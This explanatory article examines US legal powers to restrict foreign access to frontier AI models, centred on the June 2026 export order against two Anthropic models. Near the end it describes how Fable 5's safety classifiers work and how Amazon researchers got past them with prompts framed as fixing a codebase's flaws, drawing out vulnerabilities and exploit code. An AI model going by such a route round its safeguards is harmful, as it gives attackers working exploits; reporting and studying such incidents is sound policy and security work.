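# Government controls on which organisations may use the strongest AI models

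## What the controls restrict and who sets them

In 2026 the United States government began to decide which companies and people could use the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Until then, the developers had decided this themselves. The controls most affect two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They are mainly a response to worries about computer security, because the newest models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks better than all but the most skilled human specialists. The bank JPMorganChase was among the first organisations to use such a model.

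The controls range from a letter with legal force to an informal request. Nearly all restrict using a model rather than possessing it, and much of what they can achieve depends on that difference.

### Weights and hosted access

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell hosted access. The customer sends a question or a file of code over the internet, the model processes it on computers run by the provider or its cloud partner, and the provider sends back the answer without sharing the weights.

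A customer may get access to a model through a cloud provider instead of its developer. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists four ways to access one restricted model: Anthropic's own interface and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that uses the model through its usual cloud supplier is still a hosted user, because its requests are processed on machines it does not control.

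A provider can withdraw access to a hosted model by no longer processing requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing two models from all users. If someone holds a copy of a model's weights, the developer can ask them to delete it, or sue, but cannot make the copy stop working. The holder can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards.

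Hosting a model also lets the provider monitor how customers use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default rule that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A government that may want to change its mind about who uses a model needs the model to stay hosted, so that the provider can withdraw access. This puts customers at risk, because a bank that builds its security testing around a hosted model can lose access to it in an evening.

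### The vocabulary of export control

Much of the legal language comes from the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations, which cover goods, software and technical knowledge. The terms are easiest to explain with an ordinary product, so suppose a company in Ohio makes infrared cameras.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A company in the United States exports when it ships a camera to a buyer in Germany or emails that buyer the design files. If the buyer then sends the camera on to India, that is a reexport, and the US rules can still apply.

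If an engineer who is a Chinese citizen reads design drawings while working at an Ohio plant on a temporary visa, US law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives infrared camera technology as an example, and guidance from the University of Pittsburgh says a deemed export can happen "even if nothing ever leaves the research lab". A conversation may also count as one. The rule covers technology and source code (the text of a program as people write it) but not object code (the compiled form that a computer runs).

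The engineer in this example is a foreign person, but would no longer be one after receiving a green card, because BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt permanent residents, citizens and protected persons such as refugees. Organisations can also be foreign persons under Boston College's *Key Definitions*, as a bank incorporated in France would be.

An export licence is the government's written permission for an activity "as specified on the application", according to UA Little Rock's glossary. So if the Ohio company obtains a licence to send its designs to one German buyer, it cannot use that licence for another buyer. BIS states explicitly that not every item under the regulations needs a licence. Some further rule has to require one.

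These definitions don't fit hosted AI well. When a user in Frankfurt queries a model in Virginia, the user receives only text, and it is unclear whether this counts as a shipment of the model or a release of the technology behind it. Even so, the June order covered use by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Covering those employees seems to extend the deemed-export idea to a hosted service.

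### Why models that find flaws prompted the controls

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

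Earlier models could already find software flaws, but Claude Mythos Preview is much better at turning them into attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more cases.

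Testers ran the models on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five, where five means complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched targets.

Skill was no longer much of a barrier either. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. The work also didn't require much money. The thousand runs that produced the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic had not trained the model for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that any developer who builds a better programming model should expect something similar.

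The case for limiting release rests on timing, because the same model can help to repair software or to break into it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end, as happened with fuzzers, the tools that feed programs random input until they crash. But they warned that attackers could be ahead in the short term if developers were careless about release. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched when they wrote. A restricted release gives defenders time to patch, but only until somebody else has an equally capable model. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* was already describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos.

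Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations and said that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

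OpenAI's parallel programme, Daybreak, began on 11 May. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes a version of GPT-5.5 for general purposes and another, with "Trusted Access for Cyber", for most defensive work. OpenAI reserved the top tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised tasks under controlled conditions. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This approach differs from Anthropic's, but the difference is easy to overstate, because OpenAI also restricts access. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in June, was still limited to verified defenders, with stronger monitoring and review than for ordinary users.

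### Which body decides what

Several agencies share responsibility. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, assigns many of the tasks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

- The Commerce Department, through BIS, decides which exports need a licence and who receives one. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the June letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
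- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also within Commerce, tests models under agreements with their developers. Its findings can inform a decision about access, but the order gives it no power to make one.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides through its director whether a model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold and make it a "covered frontier model".
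- The Treasury leads the formation of a clearinghouse in which government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which repairs come first.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, sets binding security directives for civilian federal systems. It also has the job of helping operators such as community banks to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.
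- The National Cyber Director, a White House official, advises on the threshold and the clearinghouse. The order reserves no final decision for this office.

No single agency is responsible for choosing the trusted partners, the organisations that get a restricted model early. The order refers only to developers collaborating with "the Federal Government" on the selection. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating the choice, while a White House official said that the administration did not give approvals for releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

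### Four kinds of control

A provider must comply with a binding order even if it disagrees. In the clearest case, the June letter, Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for the order but complied the same day. Customers had no warning and no part in the decision.

A government request is not legally binding. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model on 26 June because the administration had asked it to. The framework set up by Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and the order's model-review section may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

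It is unclear how free the companies are to decline. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The sequence of events gives that description some support. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the binding order to its chief rival, and as early as May people at leading AI companies had told Axios that the companies saw a need to cooperate to avoid harsher steps. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had completed the framework without disclosing it, so outsiders cannot settle the question by reading it.

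Providers also set their own rules for customers. Glasswing and Daybreak both began with the company choosing or verifying users and attaching conditions. Such rules can split one model into two products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is available only to organisations the company has vetted. A provider can loosen or tighten these terms when it likes, as OpenAI did when it introduced two access tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

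A government can also restrict the customer instead of the provider, by banning the use of a product. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, and that Anthropic sued to overturn it. The designation does not stop Anthropic from selling to other customers. The June order, by contrast, aimed to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

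One model can come under several of these controls within a few weeks. Anthropic first voluntarily limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, then withdrew it under the June order, then restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. An organisation that loses access therefore has to find out which control caused the loss before it knows whether to contact the provider, BIS or a contracting agency.

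| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 5 May | Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| 11 May | OpenAI launches Daybreak | Engadget |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
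| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Arab News |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the export order | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI restricts a new model at the government's request; Anthropic announces approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model | AsiaOne |
| Mid-July | The White House launches the AI clearinghouse | *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* |
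| 3 August | The White House says that the voluntary framework is final but does not publish it | Wang |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces two Daybreak access tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program to three access tiers | Anthropic |
| 13 October | The framework remains unpublished | Conner |
| After 6 October | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations | Anthropic |

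## Choosing a legal power to restrict access

Congress has not passed a law on who may use an AI model, so an official who wants to keep foreign users away from one has to use a power made for something else. The closest is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations. The official must identify an item that the regulations cover and somebody who exports, reexports or transfers it. This works well for physical goods such as machine parts, but with a hosted model both requirements are open to argument, and the official must meet them however strong the security reason is.

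### A letter to one company

The quickest option is an is-informed letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The company must stop those transactions at once or apply for one. Nobody outside the government sees a draft or comments on it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and public rules often follow them. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

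The chip letters concerned particular products and Chinese buyers. The letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 required the company to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person in any country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter, each with its own conditions.

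The first ground is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, which deals with emerging and foundational technologies. Subsection (b)(1) allows the Commerce Secretary to use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This could describe an is-informed letter. But the power extends only to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), through a process that involves Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. The agencies must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a period for public comment. On the plainest reading, Commerce can use an interim control only after the technology has been identified, to fill the gap until it publishes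 a full regulation.

Identifying technologies to control has been slow. BIS once tried to sort them into "emerging" and "foundational" but found that this sometimes delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. BIS now calls them all "Section 1758 technology", after the provision's number in the original act. This avoids some argument over classification, but the agencies still have to consult each other and the public.

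In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had done this for the two models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one. He contrasted such letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That difference explains why a letter is fast, but it doesn't answer the representatives' question, because reviewing licence applications is a separate procedure from identifying a technology under section 4817(a).

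The second ground avoids this problem because it requires no prior identification or public comment. Under section 744.22 of BIS's regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS may notify a single company that it needs a licence for any item the regulations cover. BIS must first find an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," a military-intelligence end use or end user.

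The difficulty with section 744.22 is its narrow scope. It covers military-intelligence end users, which are intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The countries covered are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups of countries that include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. These countries' civilian spy agencies fall under a different section. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some basis in the public record, but they know of no precedent for using section 744.22 to require a licence for every foreigner.

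The government could reply that "diversion" covers more than direct sales. A GRU officer could open an account by posing as a consultant in Lisbon, and a control limited to users in Russia would miss them. This is a fair argument for looking beyond the named countries when a provider can't tell who its users are. The argument weakens the more the provider knows about the user, and is weakest for users such as a large bank in Toronto or an engineer employed by Anthropic itself.

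BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. This suits a supplier to the GRU, but on its face the same presumption would apply to the bank in Toronto. Perhaps for that reason, Commerce reopened access by changing the letter instead of granting licences one at a time. An official can loosen an is-informed letter as quickly as impose one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter, dated 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex.

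Critics dislike this speed and privacy. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler answered a similar criticism from a Republican by doubting that more regulation "equates to more national security". According to S&P Global, he also warned that BIS could restrict the models of developers that stayed outside the voluntary process in the June executive order. A letter to one developer can therefore influence others that never receive one, although it doesn't show them how to avoid restrictions themselves.

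### A published entry on the control list

A published rule is the better tool when the concern is a capability rather than one company. The Commerce Control List, for example, gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters can use to look up which destinations need a licence.

For a while, the list had an entry for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091. It covered only the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to test the model. But this number measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's skill at finding software flaws, and a developer with better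 training methods can get the same skill from fewer operations.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 May as the general date for compliance. Commerce announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS did not enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS deleted most of it, including 4E091, in an interim final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

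When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, the export control list still had an entry for model weights, but it was not being enforced. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's early analysis of the order, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But reviving the entry would not have had the same effect as the letter, because weights never leave the provider's servers when a customer uses a hosted model. Foreign customers of the hosted model, such as a bank in Frankfurt, would have been unaffected. The control would mainly have affected Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the fault that worried the government.

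An official who wants a published control on models now has to write a new one. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no other place on the list. BIS would identify the technical features that cause concern and publish them under that number, so that every developer could see the threshold. But the government's current threshold for cyber capability, under Executive Order 14409, is classified, and a useful public description might disclose part of what the classification protects.

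A published rule can take effect quickly once an agency has drafted it. Both the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule were interim final rules, which BIS puts into force first and opens to comment afterwards. The drafting takes time. In May 2025 BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule it published in November 2026 contains no control on models.

### Controls on the chips

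The November rule restricts computing power. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. BIS also said the rule should stop companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting chips in third countries. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors might otherwise rent them in a data centre in Malaysia.

The new section 744.24 restricts the export, reexport and transfer of advanced chips, and servers containing them, to some data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A licence is required when the seller knows that the chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second,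 multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of those chips. Morrison Foerster point out that an operator has to add up the computing power of data centres that it links to work as one, and that the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already provide such customers with more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

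The rule controls computing but not hosted models. It makes it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, or run downloaded ones on a large scale, on rented hardware abroad, although a cluster just under the threshold could still run many copies of a model. Its only direct effect on models is to delete the entry for their weights. It also largely excludes American data centres, because a chip that a US company buys and runs in Virginia never crosses a border. Anthropic can use such a chip to answer a question from Shanghai without coming under section 744.24, although its own terms or another law may forbid it.

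BIS also avoided deciding whether remote access is an export. It requires a licence to ship the chip, which clearly is an export, and remote customers matter only as part of the buyer's intended use of the chip. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the long-standing exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it. Officials can't easily use the same approach for a model on an American server, because a foreigner can use the model without anything being shipped.

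The headquarters test is easier to copy. It depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its head office. It covers a Chinese bank's subsidiary in Singapore but not a British bank in London, regardless of their staff's nationalities. It also seems to exclude a French bank's branch in Shanghai, though it might cover a separate company with its own head office there. The June letter's test was whether each user was a foreign person, which a provider can rarely tell from an account. Corporate ownership can be hard to trace too, but banks and cloud companies already trace it for other purposes.

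The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying companies with an American headquarters or parent. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, and *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives its Federal Register citation.

### Powers that do not need an export

Some existing powers apply to services, so officials can use them without proving that anything left the country. Section 744.6 of the regulations limits what US persons may do for certain foreign programmes. In an advisory opinion for a cloud provider, BIS (2009) explained that the section can cover work "unrelated to exports", and that a provider would need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist a missile or chemical weapons project. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*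 (2021) extended the limits to support for military-intelligence end uses and end users.

This power is probably the closest legal match for the fear that foreign military hackers will use an American model. An American provider that knew a customer was working for the GRU would seem to need a licence to serve it, whether or not an answer on a screen counts as an export. BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a provider can't protect itself by ignoring the evidence. But the power depends on knowing something about a particular user or use, so it could not have justified an order that covered all foreigners.

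Sanctions law is another option. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, finds sanctions law a weaker basis than export control. Sanctions law has no counterpart to the is-informed letter, and the government might have to cite an emergency order on information technology that was designed for imports. The Act also forbids controls on the flow across borders of "informational materials", which include books and films and might include a model's answers.

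Section 4817 has a version of this last limit, although the essay presents the export regulations as lacking it. Subsection (b)(4) bars the Secretary from using the section to control any technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which contains the protection for informational materials. If a court accepted that a model's answers were informational materials, the objection would also affect one of the two grounds for the June letter.

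### New legislation

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives has passed, would fill much of the gap by adding "remote access" to the exports, reexports and transfers that Commerce can already control. Remote access means access by a foreign person, over the internet or another network, to a controlled item located elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but it would not need their approval.

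The sponsors had chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, describes the bill as closing a loophole that lets foreign adversaries reach American technology they can't buy. But the bill's wording could also cover models. A model on a server in Virginia could be the item, and a bank employee in Frankfurt who queries it would have remote access. The bill would settle only one of the two disputed steps, because Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction.

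The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December. The last step recorded in PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* is the House bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate doesn't pass the House bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to start again.

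Others want a law written specifically for AI models. Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model's deployment when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Unlike export controls, such a law could restrict use by Americans, including criminals who jailbreak a model. American users lost access after the June letter only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners.

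### Whether hosted access is an export

The June letter assumed that Commerce already had the power the Remote Access Security Act would give it. Whether Commerce had that power depends on how the law treats an exchange in which the employee in Frankfurt receives only text from the model in Virginia.

BIS's own advisory opinions favour the critics. In 2009 the agency told a cloud provider that selling computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The provider therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. A second opinion, in 2011, found that cloud providers with foreign IT staff were not making deemed exports. Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011) observes that these opinions put the burden of compliance on the cloud user rather than the provider. The third, BIS's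 *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that foreign customers used on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the software was a type of encryption product that would have needed a licence if delivered directly.

Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website when Commerce sent its letter. A 2016 rule supports the same reading, because it requires a "release" of technology to reveal something about the technology, and theoretical or potential access is not enough. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user who sees only a model's answers learns nothing about its weights or architecture, so calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

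Critics also argue that the House would have had little reason to pass the pending bill if Commerce could already control remote access. The bill's sponsors likewise wrote in the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access".

The argument from the bill would not be enough on its own, though. Legislators often pass bills to remove doubt about a power, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what a 2018 statute means.

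The government has better arguments than the ones in its letter. An advisory opinion covers only the facts the applicant described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The customers in that case ran programs on rented machines, and the provider couldn't see what they were running. A frontier model, by contrast, contributes know-how that the customer may not have. BIS also allowed for this argument in 2014, when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software.

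Rozenshtein argues that a model's answers might themselves be technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Some software for carrying out cyberattacks is controlled, so instructions for building it might qualify, and a provider whose model gives them to a foreign user has plainly sent them abroad. This theory doesn't depend on treating access to the model as a release of the model, but it covers only the dangerous answers, which would exclude most of what a bank asks for. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the provider's safeguards can't block the dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the June letter named the two models, not their outputs, and identified no controlled item that the outputs would help to make.

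Another possible argument concerns distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this, so access can transfer some of a model's ability without transferring its weights. The essay compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. The comparison works well for a foreign employee in the United States but less well for a user in Frankfurt, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

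The security case was more concrete than the legal one. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Kessler testified that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If the government was right about the facts, it had good reason to act within hours. But those facts bear on whether the risk was unacceptable, not on whether a hosted service is an export, and Congress gave Commerce power over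 exports rather than over every dangerous use a foreigner might make of an American computer.

The letter required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the models, so if hosted access is none of these, the letter didn't restrict it. In Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". A customer with employees in Canada has sued on the related ground that Commerce exceeded its authority. A company that received such a letter and kept its service running, on the theory that hosted access isn't covered, would risk breaking the law, since section 4819 makes it unlawful to violate an order or regulation under the act.

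Accepting the government's reading would also affect customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider indirect use of a model as well as direct logins. An internal tool or automated agent may send requests to a restricted model without the employee knowing, and if that employee is a foreign national, the company may have made a deemed export. A bank in New York with foreign programmers would have to check its tools and agents as well as its direct users. Mayer Brown warn that the same reasoning could extend to any cloud product that finds software vulnerabilities, though they say it could also be read more narrowly, as covering only the offensive abilities of these particular models.

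The legal texts support the critics more than the government on ordinary hosted use. The government's best arguments cover only dangerous outputs and services to users it has reason to link with foreign military intelligence. An official who needs to stop access immediately will still use the letter, because the recipient is likely to comply before disputing it. A restriction on hosted access that is meant to last for years needs a new statute.

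| Power | What it can restrict | Speed and procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Specified exports by one company | Immediate and private; section 4817 first requires identification of the technology, section 744.22 a finding of risk | Hosted access may not be an export; section 744.22 concerns named countries |
| Entry for model weights (ECCN 4E091) | Transfers of closed weights above a training threshold | Needs a new rule, since BIS deleted the entry in November 2026 | Does not reach ordinary hosted users |
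| Holding category (ECCN 0Y521) | Models with published technical features | Needs a published rule; not yet used for these models | The government must disclose its criteria; the export question remains |
| Remote-access rule (section 744.24) | Advanced chips for data centres that serve companies with Chinese or other embargoed headquarters | In force since 19 November 2026; comments until 19 January 2027 | Covers computing, not hosted models |
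| Limits on US persons' services (section 744.6) | Support for certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence users | Already in force | The provider must know about the use or user |
| Sanctions | Dealings with foreign persons, including some cloud services | Needs a suitable emergency order | Protection for informational materials |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign access to controlled items over a network | Passed by the House; needs the Senate and the President, then action by Commerce | Not law; the model must still be a controlled item |

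## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the first export order on access to an AI model, a letter imposing a licence requirement. He relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew it in a third on 30 June. By then Anthropic had changed its product and made promises to the government, and one of its customers had gone to court. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

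### The release and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, as do the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. One of Fable 5's main safeguards is a set of safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as dangerous.

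Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set these classifiers. They block requests to build a chain of exploits, which are plainly dangerous, and requests to look for vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only those. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

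Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, though the company expected people to find narrower ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. No law made such an approval binding, so officials could still change their minds.

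Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Within two days of the release, Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

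Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she also described a multi-stage process whose output could help someone find vulnerabilities and write test scripts that could become attack code. Both descriptions can be true, because a script that proves a flaw is real is useful to a programmer fixing it and to an intruder exploiting it.

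*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that the government learned of it almost by accident. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. The government may have been more involved than this suggests, since Fortune (2026) cites a source who told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

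### The letter of 12 June

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. A company can switch off a hosted model in 90 minutes but can hardly train and test a new safeguard in that time. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor but did not persuade the officials, and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

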